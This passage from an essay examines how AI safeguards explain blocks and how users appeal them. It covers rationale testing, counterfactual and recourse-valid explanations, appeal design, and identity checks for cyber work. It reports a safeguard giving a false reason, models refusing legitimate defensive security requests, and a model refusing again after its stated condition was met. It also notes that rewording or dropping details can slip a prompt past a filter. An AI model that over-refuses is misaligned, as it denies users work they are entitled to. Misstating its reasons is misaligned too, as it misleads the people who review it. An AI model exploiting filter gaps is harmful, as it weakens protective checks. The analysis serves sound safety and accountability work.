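Suppose the filter on *import_041.txt* is a safeguard model that gives the reviewer this rationale: "The file contains an encoded program that installs itself on the reader's computer, which breaks the rule against creating malware." The model also quotes the rule and the first 60 characters of the encoded text. All the results below are invented.

The provider first checks the quotations, and both are exact. It then runs the safeguard 20 times on the same file, and the safeguard blocks it 19 times. Of the 19 rationales, 12 mention a program that installs itself, five mention hidden content, and two describe the user as trying to evade antivirus software. The reasons vary enough to raise some doubt, so the provider tests edited versions of the file.

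| Version of the file | Blocks in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Encoded text deleted | 0 |
| Everything except the encoded text deleted | 19 |
| Encoded text replaced by an encoded poem of the same length | 18 |

The first two edits support the rationale, since the encoded text was both necessary for the block and enough to cause it. The poem contradicts the rationale, because the safeguard still blocks the file almost every time even though the poem contains no program. The safeguard is therefore reacting to long encoded passages, whatever they contain. A truthful rationale would be that the file contains a long encoded passage of a kind attackers use to hide programs.

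Each check would have missed the false reason on its own. The safeguard could quote the text exactly and still make a false claim about what it contained. Repeated runs gave somewhat different reasons, but a safeguard that gave the same false reason every time would have passed. Deleting the passage removed both the supposed program and the encoding, so it could not show which of them mattered. The poem worked only because somebody thought of the right alternative.

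The removal test can also make a truthful rationale look false. If the file had contained real malware as well as the encoded logo, either one might have been enough to cause a block. In that case, the file would still have been blocked after the malware was removed, and a rationale that cited the malware would have failed the test.

These checks need little human time. In the illustrative service with 10 million requests and 10,000 blocks a day, running the filter 80 times for every block would add 800,000 runs, or 8 percent, since the filter normally runs once per request. Checking only the 500 blocks that users appeal would add 0.4 percent. Producing good edits is harder, as the clinician's audit showed.

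### Rebutting a reason that played no part

Given the false reason, the file's owner would appeal by proving that it contains no program. The reviewer could agree and release the file, but the safeguard would still block the next logo. If many users appealed this way, the provider might retrain the filter on examples of harmless programs, which would not help because programs did not cause the blocks. A false reason can also help an attacker, who may be able to disprove it even when the block was correct on other grounds.

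There is a serious argument that a reason matters because of what it commits the decision-maker to, even if it did not cause the decision. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote in 1929 that judges often reach a decision by a "hunch" and work out the justification afterwards. Officials do the same, and people still appeal against the decisions of both.

American administrative law partly works this way. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds that the agency gave. If those grounds fail, the court can't uphold the order, whatever the officials privately thought. The agency can then decide again for a better reason, as the SEC did in that case. In 2019, however, the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

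An AI provider could adopt a similar rule and lift a block when the user disproves the stated reason, unless a reviewer finds another violation, states it and lets the user answer that too. The owner of the logo would then win an appeal against the rationale as written. A provider is unlikely to accept this rule for requests about biological weapons, where a poorly worded rationale could lead it to release a dangerous answer, but it could for most ordinary blocks.

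The provider would have to impose this commitment from outside because a safeguard, unlike a judge who can read earlier rulings and feel bound by them, normally decides each request without access to its earlier rationales. A model that gives "too long" as its reason should accept shorter texts, but GPT-4.1 went on refusing some pages after the researchers had shortened them. *Position* (2026) suggests using training to instill the commitment. Developers would construct new inputs from the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning, and train the model to behave on them as that reasoning implies.

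A rule that holds the provider to its stated reason is probably enough for a single blocked prompt, because the user mainly wants the request to go through. It is not enough where EU law entitles someone to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". It is also not enough for an account ban, because a user who disproves the stated reason can lose a new account for the real, undisclosed one. In those cases the provider should run the checks before it sends the reason.

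## Writing a reason the user can act on

A reason can pass all of those checks and still not help the user decide what to do. Telling the owner of *import_041.txt* that the file contains a long encoded passage would be true, but the owner still wouldn't know whether to delete the passage, explain it or give up. A reason's contents should depend on what the reader wants to do next.

### Counterfactual explanations and their three purposes

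Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a decision by describing how the facts would have to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and says it would have approved the loan at £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to the result, and other values that would have led to a different result with everything else unchanged. Many such explanations can be true of one decision, and the ideal one changes the facts as little as possible.

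The lender can find these statements by trying different inputs, so it doesn't have to explain how the model works. Wachter and colleagues meant them to help people understand a decision, contest it, and change something to get a favorable decision next time. The sentence about income seems to serve all three purposes. The applicant learns that income mattered, can object if the lender recorded the wrong figure, and, if the figure is right, knows how much more to earn.

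Wachter and colleagues accept that such statements don't show how a whole system works or whether it is biased. The advice is also reliable only while the model stays the same, so they suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for that applicant or promise by contract to approve the loan once the applicant meets the stated condition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) also points out that a change in a variable may not correspond to anything a person can do.

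### Why contesting and changing need different information

Someone seeking recourse, the third purpose, accepts the decision as correct and wants to get a different one next time, while someone contesting a decision believes it was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) shows why one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. Suppose a hiring model rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The first fact tells him what to do next, and the second gives him grounds for a complaint. People usually can't change the characteristics that an employer is forbidden to consider, so facts that help with one purpose rarely help with the other. An employer that can choose which explanation to send has an obvious motive to send the one about experience.

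A counterfactual is also a roundabout way to find a mistake in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She would find the mistake only if the bank happened to send her a counterfactual about that ratio, whereas a copy of her record would always show it. A provider that blocks a prompt can likewise show the user what the filter read, including files and search results.

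Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that a strange counterfactual proves only that the model makes mistakes somewhere near this case, which is true of most models. They identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards:

- a fact that the system had wrong, if the correct fact would reverse the result;
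- relevant evidence that the system never considered, such as the drafts and version history of a student accused of cheating;
- disagreement among equally good models.

Disagreement among filters is evidence of possible error. Suppose a provider trains ten filters that differ only in their random starting points. They perform equally well overall, but seven block a certain request and three allow it. If the request should be blocked, three filters are wrong, and if it should be allowed, seven are. A filter picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The user could never find this out alone, and training ten filters is expensive. A provider with a wide safety margin may also have accepted that chance on purpose.

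### A true reason that leads to a second denial

A true reason may not be enough even for someone who only wants a different result. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) describes an invented family applying for public housing in the United States. The family breaks two separate rules, one excluding families with net assets above $100,000 and the other excluding families who own a home suitable for them to live in.

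The language model Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application and had to explain the denial. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. The excess assets were a real reason for the denial, but the explanation omitted a second problem, the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will deny the application again, and the family will have lost time and possibly money.

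An explanation has what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. The request must stay the same because a student refused one kind of grant could otherwise always "succeed" by applying for another.

Let *D*(*x*) be the decision on request *x*, and let *G* be the facts that define what the person wants. Let Δ be the facts the explanation cites, leaving out any in *G*. The explanation is recourse-valid if some request *y* that differs from *x* only in Δ has *D*(*y*) = allow.

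A "reason" here is a smallest set of facts that, together with *G*, guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. If *G* alone does not force a denial, the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ shares at least one fact with every reason.

This holds because, if Δ contains no fact from one of the reasons, changing Δ leaves that reason intact, and it is enough to guarantee a denial. Conversely, if no change to the facts in Δ would reverse the denial, the facts outside Δ must be enough to guarantee it. They therefore contain a complete reason, none of whose facts are in Δ.

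Suppose a company's database is closed to employees who haven't completed security training, and to anyone connecting from outside the office. If an untrained employee tries to connect from home, there are two separate reasons for the refusal. An explanation that cites only one fails, because fixing that problem leaves the other in place. Now suppose the rules instead block untrained employees only when they connect from outside the office or at weekends. If the same employee tries from home on a Saturday, one reason is that they are untrained and outside the office, and the other is that they are untrained and it is the weekend. An explanation that gives either reason in full will work, because both include the missing training, and completing it removes both obstacles.

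A provider can therefore tell from its rules alone, before any model writes a word, whether giving one correct reason will be enough.

### How often models' explanations give recourse

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into small programs that decide every case exactly. Two control access to documents and to a code repository, two decide which software containers may run on a computer cluster, and three cover American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95 percent of denials with two or more reasons could not be reversed by resolving only one of them. In the code repository, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so resolving any one of them reverses the denial.

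Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 denials. Half of the denials had several reasons and half had one, and the larger models explained only those with several. Each prompt contained the request, the decision and usually the rules, and the standard version asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the denial. A manual check of 200 explanations gave the same verdict 95 percent of the time.

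When a denial had one reason, whether a small model's explanation cited that reason truthfully was a good predictor of whether it gave recourse (0.93, where 0.5 is guessing). When a denial had several reasons, the same test was no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 across all 20 models. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason, 37 percent still left the person denied.

When Arunkumar V asked three language models to judge whether the reasons were correct, they had the same problem. They rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 at identifying the ones that gave recourse. When the models were asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and the weakest judge 0.67. A provider that audits its explanations should therefore test the judge on cases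 with known answers, then ask it about the outcome.

On denials with several reasons, open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters gave recourse in 23 to 70 percent of cases, and those with 27 to 32 billion did so in 44 to 97 percent. Five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave it in 92 to 99 percent. When four of the open models reasoned before answering, their rates rose from 40–77 percent to 89–99 percent. All groups did worse as the number of reasons increased.

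| Number of reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models that reason first | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

On the hardest cases, more reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76 to 93 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76 to 78 percent.

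The test gave every possible combination of facts equal weight, so it doesn't show how many real applicants have several problems at once. Arunkumar V notes that, according to official guidance to American lenders, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. When an applicant has several problems, a lender can follow that guidance and still leave out the reason that will cause the next refusal.

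### Which instructions helped

In Arunkumar V's tests, adding one sentence that asked the model for every rule that caused the denial raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90 percent, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. It also made the explanations longer, and most of the small models cited more facts that had played no part in the denial. The more obvious remedy, asking the model to tell the person exactly what would need to change, made almost no difference on the three small models where it was tried.

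Asking the model to write for the person instead of the audit log helped nine of 11 small models, and the average gain across all 11 was 14 points. Most of this gain came from removing the four-sentence limit, so a provider that confines its reasons to a short error message may be partly responsible for reasons that users can't act on.

The best results came when the program computed all the reasons and the model put them into words. With this method, three small models gave recourse in 95 percent of cases on average. Where a provider has exact rules, it makes sense to use the language model only for the wording.

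Recourse validity is a generous measure, because it counts an explanation as a success if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. For example, an explanation could mention both the family's assets and their home, but advise them only to sell the home. Arunkumar V therefore also extracted the changes that explanations actually proposed and ran the program on the altered request. When asked what would need to change, the three small models proposed something usable in 81 to 86 percent of their explanations, but following the advice led to approval in only 17 to 21 percent. Among 13 models that wrote to the person directly, including two commercial ones, the advice worked in 8 to 56 percent. Nobody checked the extraction by hand, so these figures are less certain than the others. A provider can avoid this uncertainty by running its safeguard on a change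 before suggesting it.

### How far this applies to a blocked prompt

An AI safeguard often has no list of rules to compute reasons from. Instead, a classifier scores the request, and several passages may contribute to the score. Suppose a filter blocks any request that scores 60 or more, and three passages add 40, 35 and 30 points. Deleting one passage leaves at least 65 points, so a user who acts on a notice that names only one is still blocked. Deleting any two leaves at most 40, so a notice that names two tells the user enough to get the request through. Real classifiers don't simply add points, since the meaning of a passage depends on what surrounds it. But a provider can still delete passages one by one and in combination, and see which deletions get the request through. Three passages can be deleted in seven ways and ten in 1,023, so this is practical only when few passages are suspect.

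The safeguards may also be separate systems, with one filter checking the prompt and another checking the answer. After a user fixes the prompt, the second filter may block the answer. The provider can't list that reason in the first notice, because there was no answer to check yet, but it can warn that a later check might still stop the request.

A model that explains a block also needs access to the policy behind it. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models in Arunkumar V's tests, scored 97 percent with the rules and 58 percent without them. On public housing, its score fell from 100 to 15 percent. A chatbot trying to explain a separate filter's decision may also lack the policy, which could be why Gao and colleagues found that some users received nonsensical answers.

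Replacing "exploit" with "test case" may get a prompt past a filter, but it doesn't make the request any safer. In Freiesleben and colleagues' account of recourse, the true situation has to change along with the decision. Somebody who earns more money, for example, really is more likely to repay a loan. The provider should therefore suggest only changes that remove the risky part of the task, not changes in wording.

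In many cyber requests, the disputed fact is the user's purpose, which the user cannot prove by rewording the request. Anthropic says that in its "high-risk dual use" category, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Campbell and colleagues studied student defenders and found that models refused 43.8 percent of their requests to harden systems against attack and 34.3 percent of their requests to analyse malware. Deleting a mention of authorisation made refusal less likely, so a truthful counterfactual explanation for some of these refusals would have been: "If you had not said you were authorised, the model would have helped." That explanation would be strong evidence of a fault in the safeguard, but it would be terrible advice because it would encourage users to leave out relevant information.

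Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of changes themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the system. For a safeguard, it is probably better for the reviewer to run the tests, since an attacker would use them to look for gaps.

Some requests should have no route to approval. Anthropic bars extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level of its verification programme. A notice about such a block should state plainly that neither new wording nor proof of identity will help. Similarly, in the public housing rules, 86 percent of the denials with several reasons depended on facts that an applicant can't change, such as immigration status. Arunkumar V did not measure whether model outputs disclose this when it applies.

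A refusal can offer no recourse and still allow an appeal. The owner of the encoded logo needs a way to show that the file contains no malware, not advice on getting malware approved.

### A template for a reason

To support an appeal, a reason must state the rule, the passage that triggered it, what the safeguard inferred from that passage, and the evidence that would change the result. The message Helton received left out the passage and the inference.

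Suppose a developer maintains a small web server, and a researcher has published a flaw that lets anyone crash it. The developer pastes in the report and writes, "Write a patch for this, then write a script that triggers the crash so I can check that the patch works." A filter blocks the request. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers are not meant to block benign uses such as fixing known flaws, but it does block the automatic generation of exploits, and the script could be one. If the only reason given is a category such as "cyber", the developer can't tell which half of the request caused the block.

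| Part | What it should contain | Filled in for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | What the provider forbids, and the nearest thing it allows | We block requests to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. We allow patches for known flaws. |
| Passage | Everything that would have to change for the request to pass | "then write a script that triggers the crash". We found no other cause in your message. |
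| Inference | What the safeguard took the passage to mean | The filter treated the script as a tool for crashing other people's servers. |
| Evidence | What would show a reviewer that the inference is wrong or the risk is small | The published report, or the project's own tests, may already contain input that causes the crash. If so, send us a link. You do not need to prove your identity. |

The notice should then tell a developer who would rather not appeal how to proceed: "You can have the patch now by leaving out the script. We tried this, and the filter allowed it." This keeps advice about changing the request separate from the grounds for appeal. The notice should also not accuse the developer of anything, since Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges that a block does not show that the user broke the rules.

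The inference is the hardest part to write honestly. If the safeguard produces only a score, the provider doesn't know what the safeguard "took the passage to mean", and should write instead that the passage closely resembles requests for exploits. The provider should also leave out any part of the template whose details could help someone build a weapon.

The evidence should be relevant to the decision and something a reviewer can check. A promise to use the script only on the developer's own computer is weak, because anyone can make it and a single edit could point the script at another server. A published report that already contains the crashing input is stronger, because the script would then give an attacker little new information, whoever the user is. A link to the verification programme would be the wrong response to a request for the patch alone, since Anthropic says patching known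 issues requires no verification.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. The last row of the template describes the second kind. To start a review, the developer should only have to say that the filter misunderstood the script, because the link may be hard to find and the reviewer may find it faster.

If the developer wins the appeal, the provider can also use the evidence to test the filter. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of lawful requests that every new version of a safeguard must allow, whatever else it improves. In its tests, one safeguard blocked every forbidden action but still rejected lawful requests in each run. The provider could add the developer's request, with the link to the published report, to such a set.

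## Taking in appeals and checking what users say about themselves

The developer who wanted a script to crash their own web server may have a link to a published report that already contains the input that causes the crash. The link helps only if the appeal form accepts it and the provider has kept the blocked request, so that a reviewer can compare the two. The provider has to decide on details like these before the first appeal arrives.

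### What users can appeal, and for how long

The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *User Appeals*, a guide for people who run moderation teams, distinguishes appeals from "disagreement reports", which let users flag a decision as wrong without any promise that it will be reviewed. Anthropic's "Send feedback" button for downgrades works this way. Such a report is enough for a refused quiz question, as long as users know they have not filed an appeal. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals*, a standard for scoring technology companies, calls for companies to disclose when no appeal is possible, how long a review takes and what part automation plays in it.

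It helps if the appeal form opens from the block notice. TSPA points out that a link in the notice can supply most of the necessary data automatically, whereas staff who receive a general email often have to investigate to find out what the user is appealing. For a blocked prompt, the link could include the reference number, the category and the classifier version. The owner of *import_041.txt* would then only have to add that the encoded text is a logo.

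EU law gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain. An AI provider's deadline depends on how long it stores blocked prompts, because a reviewer can't judge a request that has been deleted. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers, so these customers would have to attach the request to their appeal. For everyone else, the provider should set a deadline shorter than the storage period and stop the deletion once an appeal arrives.

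The policy may change between the block and the appeal. According to TSPA, reviewers can apply the new policy, which means the platform doesn't have to train them on old versions. This is fine for a blocked prompt, since the user wants to know whether the request can go through now. But it is unfair to a banned user if the new policy is stricter, because they could lose their account for something that was allowed at the time.

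While the block stays in place during the appeal, the provider can limit the damage by offering a weaker model, letting the rest of the task continue, or allowing a banned user to download their work.

### One service's second review of a refused message

Mails.ai, a small email service, refuses to send messages that it judges to be cold marketing. According to its help page, *Ask for a second review of a refused message*, a button beside the refusal requests a second, independent judgement of the same text under the same policy. The review has four possible outcomes:

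- "overturned", which clears that exact text for 24 hours;
- "upheld", which leaves the refusal in place;
- "not appealable", which means that a fixed rule caused the block and there is nothing for a second reader to judge;
- "not blocked", which means that the service never refused the text and the sending failed for another reason.

The third outcome is honest, but a fixed rule can also be wrong, as Gao and colleagues show with the example of a ban on the word "headshot". Mails.ai asks users to send an email if it keeps refusing a whole class of legitimate messages, so that complaints about the rule reach people who can change it.

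The service also limits repeat appeals. Submitting the same text again within 24 hours returns the stored outcome, and each workspace gets ten appeals a day. Without these limits, a spammer could keep appealing until a message was cleared. If a second reader wrongly clears 5 percent of the messages that deserve refusal, ten independent judgements would give a spammer a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, of succeeding at least once. The stored outcome prevents this for identical text, but a spammer can change a comma and get a new judgement, up to the limit of ten a day.

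Limiting repeat appeals also leaves more mistaken rejections in place. One compromise is to allow another appeal only if the user adds something new. Mails.ai has no obvious way to do this, because its appeal consists of the subject and body of the refused message. A user can't explain, for example, that the recipients had asked for the message. The second reader can catch a random mistake, but will probably repeat any mistake caused by a missing fact.

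The same scheme would need changes for AI models. Clearing an exact text works for an email because the email stays the same. In a programming session, the model's next step will differ from the blocked one, so the provider would have to clear a file or a task instead.

### Room for an explanation

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Irish regulator had referred dozens of user complaints to the investigation. Meta disagreed that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

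The case ended without a ruling on whether Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will add a text box to its appeal form and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The changes are due almost three years after the Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024.

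In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the changes superficial and notes that Meta avoids a fine while unjustified account suspensions remain a problem. A text box can't reduce the number of wrongful suspensions, and it helps a suspended user only if somebody who can restore the account reads what they wrote. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Carolina Are studied people who had lost content or accounts, including activists and sex educators, and found loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals that leave room for discrimination and fraud.

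Free text also has drawbacks. TSPA warns that users can enter false claims or threaten the staff who read them, and that important legal information may reach a team with no procedure for handling it. An attacker's text may also mislead a model that reads the appeals. Fixed questions make answers easier to compare and help people who don't know what a reviewer needs, but they can steer users towards the answers the provider expects, as a trial on Reddit shows.

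### A trial of extra questions

Volunteers who moderate Reddit communities can ban users permanently, but Reddit requires them to accept appeals. A user can appeal in one sentence, but a moderator may then spend a long time reading the user's history and asking questions. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with moderators to build a system that moves some of this work to the user. They tested it from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a picture-sharing community of over 29 million users.

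The trial assigned each banned user who appealed to one of two groups at random. In the control group, the appeal went straight to the moderators. In the other group, a bot replied with a link to a form and hid the appeal until the user had completed it. The form asked users to:

- copy the reason given for the ban;
- describe what they had done and the circumstances;
- explain how they would avoid doing it again;
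- describe the rule they had broken in their own words;
- choose which of five comments the community should allow.

Half of the users who completed the form did so in under five minutes. Moderators still made every decision and could talk to the user before deciding.

| | Existing process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
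| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

About 70 percent of the users who received the form abandoned their appeals, yet moderators granted nearly as many appeals as before, and the small drop was not statistically significant. Moderators also answered 80 percent of the appeals they saw, compared with 60 percent in the control group. They liked the system and asked to have it for every ban appeal.

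The form also shielded moderators from abuse. In both groups, about 13 percent of the first messages were toxic according to Perspective, a program that scores how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. Of the 57 users in the form group who sent such messages, 52 never completed the form. Those who completed it were not significantly more abusive afterwards than users in the control group.

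### Whether wronged users also gave up

Atreja and colleagues' figures leave room to doubt their conclusion that the users who dropped out were either toxic or insincere. Of the 311 abandoned appeals, the program rated 259 as not toxic. The toxic label is also unreliable here, because users often quoted the words that had led to the ban. One message quoted an insult and then admitted that the user should not have acted in anger, yet it scored 0.8, above the cut-off of 0.7.

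The evidence on insincerity is indirect. The researchers trained a statistical model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. Users whose predicted chance was ten percentage points higher had 40 percent higher odds of completing the form. But the model learned from the moderators' past decisions, so if they had tended to reject wrongly banned users who sounded angry, it would have predicted a low chance for such users too.

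The similar number of granted appeals doesn't settle the matter either. Moderators granted 11.0 percent of all appeals in the control group and 9.5 percent in the group given the form. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.5 percentage points fewer to 2.5 points more, so the trial can't rule out that the form cut successful appeals by half. The form may also have led some deserving users to give up while helping about as many others persuade moderators who would have turned down a one-sentence appeal. The moderators said the answers gave them context they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

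The questions were also harder for people who had done nothing wrong, because someone who broke no rule can't honestly answer "Can you describe the rule you broke". The moderators said they favoured users who apologised, but they also admitted banning people by mistake, for instance after missing a joke. A granted appeal in this trial may therefore mean that the moderators forgave a real offence. Nobody recorded how many bans were wrong, so the number of wrongly banned users who gave up is unknown.

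Atreja and colleagues note that the form was only in English, which may have deterred people with another first language, and that they collected no information on who dropped out. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form wrote that they did not know why they had been banned. The researchers then added the instruction to copy the reason from the ban message, and exempted users whose message contained no reason, since those users had nothing to respond to. A provider whose notices contain only the phrase "violative cyber content" would have to exempt nearly everyone.

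It is reasonable to ask someone appealing an account ban to spend five minutes answering questions. Users might tolerate more questions than they did on r/pics, because a banned AI user loses the whole service, whereas users banned from r/pics can still look at the pictures. For a blocked prompt, the same form would deter almost everyone except people with a serious problem and people with a grudge. A single question, such as "What did the filter misunderstand?", would be enough, without implying that the user did something wrong.

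Suppose the illustrative service, which receives 500 appeals a day, 50 of them justified, adds a form that cuts the total to 150, and 60 percent of the wronged users complete it. Daily review time falls from 50 hours to 15, and the review time per correction falls from an hour to half an hour. But 20 of the 50 wronged users give up. The provider could find some of them by reviewing a random sample of abandoned appeals, which the r/pics trial did not do.

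### Appeals that do not feel fair

An appeal form can help reviewers without making users feel better treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on several kinds of appeal against automated moderation. None made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than when there was no appeal, and none increased their sense of control.

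Atreja and colleagues point out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the outcome always went against participants, whatever they wrote. A person who appeals and loses may well feel no better than one who could not appeal. The experiment is good evidence that a chance to write something doesn't by itself make a bad outcome feel fair, but it can't show how people feel when an appeal corrects a mistake.

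Perceived fairness is also a poor guide to whether a process works. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that giving people settings to control a social media feed made them more satisfied whether or not the settings did anything. An appeal button that did nothing would probably please some users too, so a provider should judge its process by the errors that process corrects.

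What the participants wrote may be more useful than their ratings. Many contested the decision itself, but Vaccaro and colleagues also found objections to the aim of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the system as a whole. These broader objections are mostly complaints about policy, so the provider can label them and pass them to the people who write the rules.

For a later study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. In their designs, the participants called for representation, better communication and more compassion. The paper also recounts how Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes under its "real name" policy. The automated system repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames like his, and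 many of them appealed. Facebook gave Brown Eyes his name back, but the system kept suspending others until the community took the story to the press.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

Facebook's policy defined a real name as the one on documents such as a driver's licence. AI providers now ask for documents too, because whether some requests are acceptable depends on who makes them.

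Checking identities can let a provider answer requests it would otherwise have to refuse. The provider in the earlier example considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, so it should refuse a group of users if more than 1 percent of them are attackers. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for help analysing a piece of malware and 50 of them, or 5 percent, are attackers. Without identity checks, the provider should refuse them all. If it checks identities and approves 90 percent of the honest users but only 2 percent of the attackers, the approved group contains 855 honest users and one attacker. Attackers then make up about 0.1 percent of the group, so the provider should answer everyone in it.

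The result depends on strict checks. If a fifth of the attackers passed, they would make up 1.2 percent of the approved group, and the provider should go back to refusing everyone. Even strict checks raise the share of attackers among unverified users. That group now has 95 honest users and 49 attackers, so about a third are attackers, and an honest person without papers has a weaker case than if the programme didn't exist. These figures are invented, but the attackers' share of the unverified group rises under any check that honest users pass more often than attackers do.

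Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. Organisations and individuals on a paid plan can apply for Defense Access. Red Team Access and the highest tier, Specialized Access, are open only to organisations, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth together with the US government. An organisation applies once, and Anthropic places it in the highest tier that the information supports.

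Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their work, and they now also have to confirm that they have the security controls required for the tier. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information. It can later narrow or withdraw what it has granted.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own code and systems. A consultancy that wants its staff to test a customer's systems has to apply separately for each service it offers. Companies that want to sell a security product built on the model can only register their interest for now.

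OpenAI has a similar route. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. In January 2026, OpenAI also began introducing a system in ChatGPT that estimates users' ages from how they use their accounts and restricts users it classes as under 18. An adult wrongly classed as a minor could restore full access by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

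The age check comes closer to an appeal than the cyber programmes do, because it corrects a specific mistake about the user and the correction takes effect quickly. It works because age is a simple fact that a document can prove. Someone who asks for an exploit can't use a document to prove that they will run it only on their own server.

### Complaints about delay, papers and exclusion

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry post written by a software developer in November, sets out most of the objections. The developer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. The developer refused to hand over an identity card or passport and wait several business days when they might be turned down anyway. They switched to GLM 5.3, an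 open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

The complaint about delay is strong. Seven business days is reasonable for a security team that plans ahead, but it is useless to a person who has just found a vulnerability in a running service. A quicker check would probably let in more attackers, so the provider can't simply promise an answer within the hour, but it could grant temporary access for low-risk work while the application is pending.

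Submitting identity papers puts applicants at risk because the papers could leak. Anthropic understandably wants them so that it can know whom to hold responsible and stop a banned attacker from returning under a new name. The same reasoning explains the security rules for approved accounts. Anyone who steals an API key, the secret code that software uses to connect to the model, can use access granted on the basis of someone else's papers. Defense Access customers therefore have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys and adopt a login method that resists phishing.

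The post's claim that applicants forfeit any exemption from data retention is also less accurate now than it was in April, when Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with zero data retention. The programme still requires retention by default so that Anthropic can watch for misuse. But Anthropic now exempts organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and it plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. A small company without such an exemption still has to let Anthropic keep its prompts, which may describe unpublished flaws in its product.

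Exclusion is the hardest of these objections to answer. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it works in, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible concerns about who might end up using a powerful tool, but an honest hospital in a country with that legal risk can't rebut them with evidence about its own conduct, because its conduct isn't the reason for the refusal. Individual researchers can't get beyond the first tier, however good their record.

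The developer's last argument, like Becker's in April, is that criminals use models without safeguards. In the GLM episode, an open-weight model was good enough for this repair, so the block gained little and lost Anthropic some goodwill. That may not hold for harder attacks, where a stronger model might make more difference.

### Why permission in advance does not replace an appeal

The developer probably did not need an exemption. Anthropic says every user can use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known issues. If the blocked step was part of the one-line fix, blocking it was a mistake under the company's own policy, and the right remedy was to correct the safeguard. If the step tested whether the flaw could be exploited, the policy may have required verification. An appeal would have settled which kind of step was blocked, whereas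 the application form deals only with the second kind.

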